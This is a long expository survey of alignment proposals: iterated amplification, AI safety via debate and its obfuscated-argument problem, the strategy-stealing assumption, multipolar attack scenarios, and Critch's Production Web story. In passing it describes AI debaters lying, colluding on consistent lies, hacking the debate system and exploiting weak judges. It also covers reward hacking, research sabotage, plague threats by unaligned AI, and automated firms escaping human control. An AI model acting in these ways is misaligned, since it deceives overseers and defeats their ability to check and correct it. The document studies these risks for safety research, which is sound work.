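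These results are decent evidence that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without training becoming unstable. They are not evidence about alignment, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim they were. The script had no values for the model to learn or violate, and every question had a correct answer that a program could calculate. The researchers also said the experiments did not show whether people could split up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI said it planned to use a human later, and that this would introduce complications.

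### What became of the approach

Amplification remained influential for some years. Many of the 11 proposals that Hubinger compared in 2020 used its basic framework. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time of his AXRP interview in December 2021.

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning brain-like AI, called the whole line of research "a dead end" in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for the scheme.) Byrnes had always doubted that its algorithms would work very well. He expects the dangerous systems to be radically superintelligent. He thinks AI trained by amplification would be too weak to matter much, either as a threat or as a defence, partly because he does not think a model can learn by imitation how to keep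 learning.

Byrnes also discussed a problem with putting an imitation of the supervisor inside the AI's own reasoning. If the AI is inventing a technology its supervisor has never heard of, the imitation may not know whether the next step is sensible. Amplification was supposed to deal with this by splitting the step into parts the supervisor could understand, but Byrnes does not believe it would.

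One commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that the arguments against amplification might therefore also rule out things models can already do. This is a fair warning against confident claims about what trained models can't do. But the commenter gave no evidence that amplification had produced that model, so the example is little evidence about whether amplification works.

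Byrnes wanted to keep one of the ideas behind amplification, an AI that does only what its supervisor would approve of. His version has a single supervisor but no copies of the model. He compared the AI to a man called Alex who admires an honest friend, Hugh. Alex wants Hugh's approval but doesn't want to get it by deceiving him, because he can already imagine what Hugh would think of that plan. Byrnes thinks an AI might work in a similar way, but he said he had no plan for building one.

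## Debate: two AI systems and one human judge

In iterated amplification, the overseer has to think of smaller questions that help answer a large one. Debate gives that job to a second AI, which looks for the weakest point in the first one's answer. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and expected the two methods to be about equally powerful, at least in theory.

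### How the game works

A debate has four steps:

1. Both AI systems see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one system wins only if the other loses, and each is trained to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the user can take the answer a system gives in step 2 without running the debate.

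Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first AI, answers Alaska, and Bob, the second, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. In a debate about whether to holiday in Bali or Alaska, the judge may never hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. But if both systems make the best move they can at every turn, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a professional's moves at Go can still watch two professionals play and see who wins.

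Each system chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope that honest play wins still depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and fail for others.

### What a limited judge can check

To see how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program, H. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The problems that H can settle then depend on the number of turns:

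| Turns | What happens | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H answers the question q alone | P |
| One | Alice offers x, and H checks it | NP |
| Two | Alice offers x, Bob objects with y, and H decides | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice and Bob keep alternating | PSPACE |

With two turns, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some x that survives every objection y. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

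Counting the prime numbers below 2^100 shows how this can work. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and how many in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they have narrowed a range of about 10^30 numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

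Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The proof assumes that the debaters can compute anything and that the judge never makes a mistake.

### The 2018 image experiment

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a digit that was hidden from the judge, a small neural network. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in all.

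The researchers compared the debates with the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels. They also tried a version in which the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start:

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar commits | Honest wins, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Committing mattered a great deal because it stopped the liar from changing the story as the pixels appeared.

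The experiment showed that the game could work under very favourable conditions. A search program chose the debaters' pixels by trying out moves on the judge, so the debaters did not learn to debate. They could not lie about what a pixel looked like, and every image had one right answer. The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in that game, but they played it only informally.

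### Two debaters working for one judge

Debate uses competition as a training method. Alice and Bob don't represent clients, and they can even be the same model. Irving and colleagues suggested using identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to keep the two sides evenly matched. They also considered giving each debater access to the other's internal activity, which would turn the pair into "one agent competing against itself."

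"AI safety via debate" suggests that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one person's verdict, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. It also suggests giving more weight to people who judge well. Both suggestions treat disagreement as a sign that someone has made a mistake. The paper has no procedure for judges who follow the argument equally well but want different things.

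The researchers give collusion as a reason to keep the game zero-sum. Nobody has a definition of honesty that would let us reward both debaters whenever both are honest, so under such a reward they could "collude and make statements that sound consistent but are both lies." One might otherwise prefer that reward, because training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. A very capable debater might also hack the system that runs the debates so that both sides win forever. The other debater could win by reporting the attempt, though the researchers were uneasy about relying on this.

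"AI safety via debate" does not discuss debaters that belong to different owners. It does consider using more than two debaters, with a new pair at each step, so that no debater has to defend a predecessor's lie. The paper gives three reasons why using only two is easier. With more debaters, the judge would have to assess individual statements in the middle of a debate, games with more than two players are harder to solve, and the most impressive results in training AI through self-play had come from two-player zero-sum games. The paper does not similarly argue that having only one judge makes the problem easier.

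### Why start with one person?

Starting with one person and one AI is easy to argue for. That case is already hard, and a researcher who can't yet solve it has little reason to begin with a thousand of each. Once someone solves it, others can try to extend the solution.

The founding papers nearly make this argument. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a related agenda at DeepMind. A user gives feedback on an AI's behaviour, and a second model learns from the feedback what the user wants and rewards the AI accordingly. When a task is too hard for the user to assess, AI systems trained earlier on easier tasks help. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, one assistant might summarise the plot while another checks the grammar.

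Leike and colleagues explicitly limited their discussion to "aligning a single agent to a single user." They used the term "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences an AI should follow and how to trade off different users' preferences. They put these questions "outside of the scope of this paper, despite their obvious importance."

They gave no reason for drawing the line there, but they said they wanted a "minimal viable product" and not a solution to every safety problem, which fits with starting small. They also claimed that their approach would work with any ethical view or legal framework, provided that people could supply enough feedback. If so, others could decide later which preferences to align the system to, without changing the method. David Krueger, a co-author, went on to write ARCHES with Critch, and that paper covers settings with many people and many AI systems.

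Christiano's 2016 case for prosaic alignment does rely on tractability, but in another sense. He argued that researchers could start at once, because most of what they would learn while building advanced AI would not change the alignment problem much. He also argued that even failure would be useful, because strong evidence that the problem was unsolvable would show people that they had to rely on coordination. This argument has no bearing on how many people the AI should serve.

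His main example even involved many parties. He imagined automated companies that could outcompete human-run ones, influence government policy and extort people. He worried that nobody knew how to make such a company represent its shareholders, or how to govern a world full of them. He did not argue that the first problem was easier than the second.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) gave the clearest statement of the tractability reason in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, where they looked at the field as a whole. They wrote that discussion had centred on "one-to-one" cases partly because of the size of the technical challenges. This explanation is plausible, and it would also be a good reason for the choice if the one-to-one case proved tractable and its solution carried over to larger cases.

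### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with people, using physics problems such as what happens to a ball on a string. Some of the judges they recruited online were inattentive, so they began to screen for people who passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words that could mean two things. One of the researchers' countermeasures let the opponent cross-examine a copy of a debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its story to fit. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy.

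They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is sound.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a huge number known to have smaller factors, though nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but if she could reliably say which, she could factor the number.

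The researchers thought debate could probably handle the factoring example, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. But for all the physics questions they had been studying, they could construct versions of the problem that were harder to recognise.

A general way for a debater to defend a false claim F is to choose a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claim both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can then split each of them in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random will find the false one about 2% of the time.

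This greatly weakens the hope that came from the theorem. An honest debater with unlimited computing power can always locate the mistake. But if the debaters can only run polynomial-time computations, Barnes and Christiano concluded, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. For problems in this class, one side can write out a complete proof of manageable length, and a checker who may use random numbers can verify it. There is little need for a debate when the whole proof is short enough to write out and check.

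Experts are often justifiably confident of things they could not prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one way of setting up a new one will get messy. Debate conveys this kind of knowledge poorly, and a trained model may have a lot of it. In the comments, Barnes added that amplification has an equivalent problem, because a person may split a question into parts that the model does not know how to answer.

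Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made some theoretical progress in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that takes exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, a problem the 2018 paper had left open.

A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes reasoning that an AI can follow from a version of it that a human can judge. If the AI's version takes 1,000 steps and the human version takes the cube of that, a human would need a billion steps. A protocol could use the short version to navigate the long one and examine only a few branches, but natural designs of this kind run into the problem of obfuscated arguments again.

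A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, addresses the problem. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater in earlier protocols can use a strategy that takes little computation but leaves an honest opponent with a task that takes far more. One reader was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

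### Experiments with AI judges

In many recent experiments, a weaker language model acts as the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the earlier results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. According to Elasky and colleagues (2026), debate helps in that case only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

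This matters because the hidden text is a substitute for an ability to out-think the judge. Irving and colleagues had proposed giving debaters extra information because few AI systems had that ability. A debater with a hidden text can often win by quoting it, but one that has thought of something the judge would never have thought of has to explain it, and the physics debates went wrong at that step.

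Debate also seems useful as a source of rewards in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than consultancy or the answer alone, in subjects where researchers can check who is right, and found that debate helps. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. The debaters became more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

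*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) varied the length of the debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the feedback instead of a person.) In the shortest version, Alice only gave an answer. In the next, Bob criticised it, and in the longest, Alice then replied to Bob. The study also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, each extra turn made the verdicts more robust during training and the answers more accurate. With the normal judge, preliminary experiments found no benefit from Alice's reply.

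Debate helped most when the judge was weakest, which is encouraging because the method is meant for judges facing questions beyond their ability. The researchers called this result tentative. If the claim in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is correct, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a person.

Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, gives an idea of how much is left to do. The sketch concerns an AI that does research inside one AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. To rely on debate, the company would have to show four things:

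- The AI has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The work it does can tolerate some errors.

Obfuscated arguments cast doubt on the second claim, and the sketch depends on research problems that were still open.

The single case has been tractable enough for researchers to prove theorems, find a specific flaw and design protocols to avoid it, and run experiments that could have gone either way. But it is not nearly solved, and companies are already deploying AI among many people with competing interests. This weakens the plan of solving the single case first and extending the solution afterwards. It doesn't show that researchers would have got further by starting with the larger case, which contains all the same difficulties.

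### From one judge to many

The simplest way to extend debate to several people is to add judges. A majority vote should help if the judges all want the true answer and make different mistakes, as with the copies in amplification. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

So far, juries of AI judges have added little. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three from five small language models on whether they could tell if answers were correct. The top models mostly made the same mistakes, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

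*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly such mistakes correlate between judges. A correlation of 0 would mean that the judges err independently, and 1 that they always err together. On one test, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for juries of MiniMax models. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

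A standard formula from statistics shows what this costs. If n judges have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent ones, and nine with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4.

A jury would probably be more varied, but some of that variety would come from its members wanting different things. The theorem can accommodate this up to a point, because it allows any polynomial-time program to be the judge, including one that counts a committee's votes. If the members have agreed on a voting rule, debate can in principle find the answer that the rule would favour after the best arguments on each side. This supports the claim by Leike and colleagues that the method does not depend on whose preferences go into it.

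But some voting rules leave the debaters with no best answer to find. Imagine that three friends are choosing between Alaska, Bali and Crete, and that they rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Alaska | Bali | Crete |
| Ben | Bali | Crete | Alaska |
| Cara | Crete | Alaska | Bali |

Two of the three friends prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Crete, and two prefer Crete to Alaska. Whatever Alice suggests, Bob can name a place that two of them like better, so she has no good opening and more training won't help. If a single judge ranked the places consistently, her best opening would be the judge's favourite, and training should teach her to find it. The three friends need another rule, such as taking turns to choose, and they can't use debate to pick the rule unless they have already agreed on how to judge that question.

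Better arguments will not always remove the disagreement either. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that reasonable people hold different moral views, and that evidence and reason alone are unlikely to persuade everyone of a single theory. They think aligning AI with one person's intentions may still be a useful step, but that people would also have to agree on principles for AI that affects all of them.

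The problem is harder when the AI systems have different owners. In training, the developer sets the rewards and can make sure that one debater gains only when the other loses, but nobody does this between companies. Suppose two airlines each send an AI to persuade a safety regulator that aircraft need less frequent inspections. Each AI may have found a flaw in the other's evidence, but both owners save money if neither mentions it. When the two capable systems agree, the regulator learns much less than a judge would from two opponents who looked for flaws in each other's evidence and found none.

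The simplification therefore keeps the hard part of questions on which everyone wants the truth. But it leaves out the main problems that arise when interests conflict: how people come to accept a common rule, and how to make rivals' AI systems expose one another when both would do better to keep quiet.

The regulator could still benefit from debate by training two AI systems of its own and rewarding each for finding faults in the other's assessment of the airlines' evidence. That would make the game zero-sum again. But the regulator would need AI good enough to find what the airlines' systems had left out, and the power to make the airlines accept its ruling.

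## The strategy-stealing assumption: can people with aligned AI keep their share of influence?

A safety regulator whose AI is as good as the airlines' can at least check what the airlines tell it. Christiano argues more generally that people with aligned AI as capable as anyone else's can do whatever their competitors do, so they should keep roughly the share of influence they started with. The idea comes from game theory.

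### Stealing a strategy

Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then use the second player's strategy herself. If the strategy called for the square she had already filled, she could mark any other square instead. An extra cross never hurts, so she would always win too. The players can't both win the same game, so the second player can't have such a strategy. John Nash used this argument in the 1940s to show that the first player can force a win at Hex, a board game without draws. The argument works because both players have the same moves, but it doesn't show which moves win.

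Jessica Taylor proved a related result for many players in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player chooses an action, and the players then divide one unit of something valuable, such as control over the future. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone chose, not on who they are. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, provided it knows how the other players choose.

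Suppose one of 100 players is an unaligned AI and the other 99 are people with aligned AI. If each person independently uses the unaligned AI's rule for choosing an action, swapping any of them with the unaligned AI would change nothing. All 100 players would therefore expect the same share of influence, and the people together would expect 99%. If the unaligned AI controlled 20 of the 100 players, the people could split into four groups of 20 that each copied it, and together they would expect 80%.

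The guarantee covers only majorities. In another game, everyone chooses one of 1,000 colours, and those who chose the most popular colour split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random colour can expect at least 99.9% of the prize. People with aligned AI could do very badly in such a game if unaligned AI controlled most of the players.

Even a majority may get less than its proportional share. Suppose five people start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. If two allies choose different colours, the other three can do no better than split two and one, which leaves the three with $2.50 in total, the same as the two allies. The three are 60% of the players but have half the money, which is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees for a group of that size.

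### Christiano's use of the argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied Taylor's result to a world in which people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. He hoped that people would end up with at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. For this to follow, any strategy that helps an unaligned AI must have a counterpart that works about as well for a group of people with similar resources. The influence people gain must also be flexible, so they can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

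The assumption seems plausible for most ways of gathering resources. An aligned AI could run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into its owner's account. Alliances are harder to copy. A group can gain by dealing mainly with people who share its values, but a group with rarer values gains less this way. Christiano also argued that, unless people cause extinction, their decisions now would mainly affect who gets what and hardly change the total to be divided, which mostly depends on distant stars. He needs a claim like this because the players in Taylor's game divide a fixed total.

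The word "stealing" misled some readers. Wei Dai worried that an unaligned AI might have a long-term plan that nobody else could observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would not have to observe its rival, because it could plan using the same procedure the rival had used. His version therefore assumes that the aligned AI is as good at planning as its rival, rather than that it knows the rival's policy, as Taylor's proof does.

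If the assumption holds, researchers can reasonably study one person with one aligned AI, without having to predict how a million competing systems will interact. They could try to build an AI that serves its owner and is about as capable as the unaligned alternative, then give everyone else a similar one. Each owner could match any competitor with the same resources, so people with aligned AI would together keep their share of influence. The alignment tax matters so much to Christiano partly because an owner whose AI is much weaker than rival AIs can't match those competitors.

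Dai pointed out that this plan works only if holding on to flexible influence gets people most of what they really want, and if the assumption is not too hard to make true. If either condition fails, he thought, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to stop anyone from building unaligned AI, or to get governments to work together to stop it.

Rohin Shah agreed that if people had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves, they would probably keep that share. But he usually worried that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, in which case he expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources. He could imagine Christiano's starting point arising if people had mostly solved alignment but a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or malice.

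### Advantages an unaligned AI might keep

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might not solve alignment at all. If every very capable AI ended up trying to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips.

Goals that are simple or easy to check may be easier to serve. People might find it easier to build effective institutions around short-term measurements than around what they really care about, and easier to unite around a simple goal than a complicated one. Christiano worried less about institutions than about AI. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but most of its influence turns into wages and dividends, which people spend as they like.

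People are also fragile. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, while an aligned AI has to keep its owner alive, partly so that she can work out what she wants. Christiano thought that, in the extreme case, people could be put into storage and revived later, though most would hate a world that made this necessary. An attacker might not need to harm the owner, because an AI that does whatever Paul wants will act differently if someone changes Paul's mind. People's values would shift more widely in the same way if some values were easier to argue for than others.

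Historically, the assumption has failed most clearly because people die and their descendants want other things. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to secure them. Christiano was not too troubled by this, because people today are the product of many generations that gave way to the next. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would let people choose whether to hand over to a new generation's values.

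Dai thought that many of these problems came from a conflict between keeping an AI corrigible, so that its owner stays in control, and competing with other AIs. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting into better positions, but he could do nothing about it unless he let his own AI choose every move. An AI that respected its owner's mistaken ideas about how to win would lose to one that didn't.

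Christiano replied that the owner would not have to give detailed instructions, such as to start a car company, and could simply ask the AI to make money and keep him in control of the company and its profits. If the owner would agree, on reflection, that other people were gathering more useful resources, the AI should gather those instead. Dai suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the narrow wishes belonged to particular training methods, and that the AI that people ended up using would know as much about valuable resources as its rivals.

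This answer explains how an aligned AI could compete, but when the owner can't follow the strategy himself, he has to rely on the AI's judgement of what he would want. Amplification and debate are meant for such cases, so the assumption depends on their success.

### What it costs to spend more

People want to live well now, while an AI that cares only about the future can invest everything it has. In 2021, during his dispute with Critch about the Production Web, Christiano estimated that if the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%, his share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

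The fall is smaller if growth is proportional to the savings rate. Suppose that income is proportional to wealth, everyone earns the same return, and nobody pays taxes, steals or fights. Suppose also that Christiano's share is small enough for the whole economy to grow at the rate of the 99% savers. When the economy has grown by a factor of G, his wealth has grown by a factor of G^(0.95/0.99), so his share has changed by a factor of

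G^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ G^(−0.0404).

For G = 10,000 this is about 0.69, a fall of 31%. His share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

The correction strengthens Christiano's point that people who spend on themselves lose their share to competitors very slowly. After 10,000-fold growth, he would have a smaller share of the world but about 6,900 times his original wealth. He also thought people could pay for their safety and present quality of life with a small part of their income.

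The result changes a great deal if the rest of the world uses unaligned AI that also earns higher returns. If its return is m times his, the exponent becomes 0.95/(0.99m) − 1:

| Return earned by the rest of the world | Part of his share that he keeps after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| Same as his | 69% |
| 10% higher | 31% |
| Twice as high | 0.8% |

In this model, a 10% difference in returns reduces people's share of influence more than the difference in savings does. Looking after people costs little compared with using inferior AI, which supports Christiano's decision to work on making aligned AI competitive. But the model assumes that everyone keeps what they own, and Christiano noted that people typically lose wealth much faster through war than through a low savings rate.

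### Threats, free riders and war

Suppose two countries each own half of everything, and both have perfectly obedient AI. One threatens to release a plague unless the other pays it. The second country can steal this strategy by making the same threat. If both carry out their threats, copying will have kept each country's share at half, but very little will be left in total.

In a comment grouping Christiano's exceptions, Lukas Finnveden traced several of them to this difference between the world and Taylor's game. Since the total isn't fixed, a party can bargain by threatening to destroy things, with unpredictable results. Some groups may accept a smaller total so that others have less. Small groups can also leave large ones to pay for protection against extinction. If a country with 90% of the world's wealth pays for pandemic defences, a country with 1% gets the same protection and can spend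 its own money on growth.

Dai also raised the case of people who want everyone dead, for example to end all suffering. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. Copying an attempt to kill everyone doesn't help people who want to live. They have to defend against it, and the symmetry argument doesn't rule out that defence takes more resources than attack.

All these failures can happen even when every AI does what its owner wants. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise there would be changes that every group preferred. He allowed that bargaining might fail, and Dai replied that coordination could be hard. Even if Christiano is right about the long run, a war could break out before groups reach those outcomes.

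### Many people with obedient superintelligence

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) described how this might happen. Herd expected developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and to make it follow orders. He expected this because people who run AI projects like power, and because an AI that follows instructions may be easier to build than one that shares humanity's values.

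The first owners of such an AI could try to prevent anyone else from building one, a step known as a pivotal act. Herd thought they probably wouldn't succeed. If AI improves fairly slowly, they would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and they might lack the nerve to try it.

More and more people would then own AGI that can improve itself. Herd feared that sooner or later one of them would order an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and attack when it was strong enough. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins.

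If owners act independently, an attack becomes much more likely as their number grows. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in any year. With nine owners, the number of nuclear powers Herd used for comparison, the chance of getting through 50 years without an attack is 0.999^450, or about 64%. With 100 owners, it is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

One commenter objected that the chance would not stay fixed, because an attacker must face everyone else, and more potential victims make a stronger deterrent. Deterrence works if the victims can strike back after a surprise attack and the attacker has something to lose. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why an unaligned AI might gamble even when it would probably lose. It might expect its developers to delete it anyway, or overestimate its chances. A ruler about to lose power could reason the same way, and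 his obedient AI might carry out an order to attack.

Another commenter saw a tension in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins and stops others from building AI, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be so difficult. The reply was that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody, and that the worst person with an AI might be the one to attempt it.

Herd expected attackers to have the advantage because it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise. Others doubted this. One thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description but was much less convinced about other fields. Like Herd, Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expected attackers to have the advantage in many scenarios, though he was writing about AI that nobody controls. He argued that people might not trust their good AI enough to let it defend them.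 One of the few remedies he thought might work was friendly AI that is not corrigible, which would mean giving up the control that Christiano wanted owners to keep.

The reply closest to Christiano's hopes was that every owner would have superhuman advice. If an attack was likely to end in disaster and a cooperative plan was available, a well-designed AI would tell its owner so before following an order to attack. Herd was not persuaded. After the discussion, he thought people might survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the systems found ways to coordinate that he had not heard of. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

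## The Production Web dispute: would aligned assistants help people coordinate?

Some of Herd's critics hoped that superhuman advisers would talk their owners out of attacking one another. A more general version of this hope is one reason for concentrating on one human and one AI. If everyone has an AI they can trust, people should reach agreements more easily, and researchers can leave problems involving many parties for later. Andrew Critch challenged this in 2021 with a story about companies, and Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and others argued with him in the comments.

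### The story

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) starts with software that does a manager's job. The software analyses a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and soon manages the staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive.

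The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and their robots can build almost anything. This network, the Production Web, can run without input from outside companies. One member company develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

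Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. A legal case against the companies is hard to make because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even the boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the facilities and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

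Critch then retells the story with different details, though every version ends in extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories after little more than a year, while giving people free houses, cars and yachts to discourage opposition.

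The repetition illustrates what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because people at the front and back can swap places without changing the destination. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Faster production methods displace slower ones, so it hardly matters which job disappears first.

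Such a process need not be harmful. Critch endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI. He thinks this competition would protect society through the same kind of process.

The concept also suggests different remedies. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one walker to leave her friends. Similarly, Critch thinks aligning or shutting down particular AI systems may not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. But he thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable, and arguably necessary.

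### Is the chief executive aligned?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the companies' AI systems were misaligned in the usual sense, because they didn't serve their owners' goals. Critch asked whether she had inferred this from the ending or could point to a decision that showed it.

Christiano agreed with Kosoy and asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. An aligned company would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as possible. But it would do all this for its shareholders, and Christiano couldn't see where it would start using its resources against them. Competition explains why companies produce and save a great deal, but not how they use the proceeds.

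Christiano asked the same about the ending. He argued that if food and oxygen were running short, an aligned AI should put as much effort into securing them as other machines put into building factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading and ask for help. He concluded that single-single alignment, if it worked well, would basically resolve the stories.

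Another commenter pointed out that companies usually try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. A company can therefore harm its shareholders while its AI does what the company tells it to. But an AI trying to help the shareholders themselves would have to notice the difference.

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, while Critch meant it as a matter of degree. He thought it was unsafe to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because small failures compound over a million decisions. He then described how a well-aligned chief executive could still take part in the Production Web story.

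At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. The chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Other boards are doing the same. They all wish the others would stop, but they never agree to stop together, and Critch suggested that antitrust law might be part of the reason.

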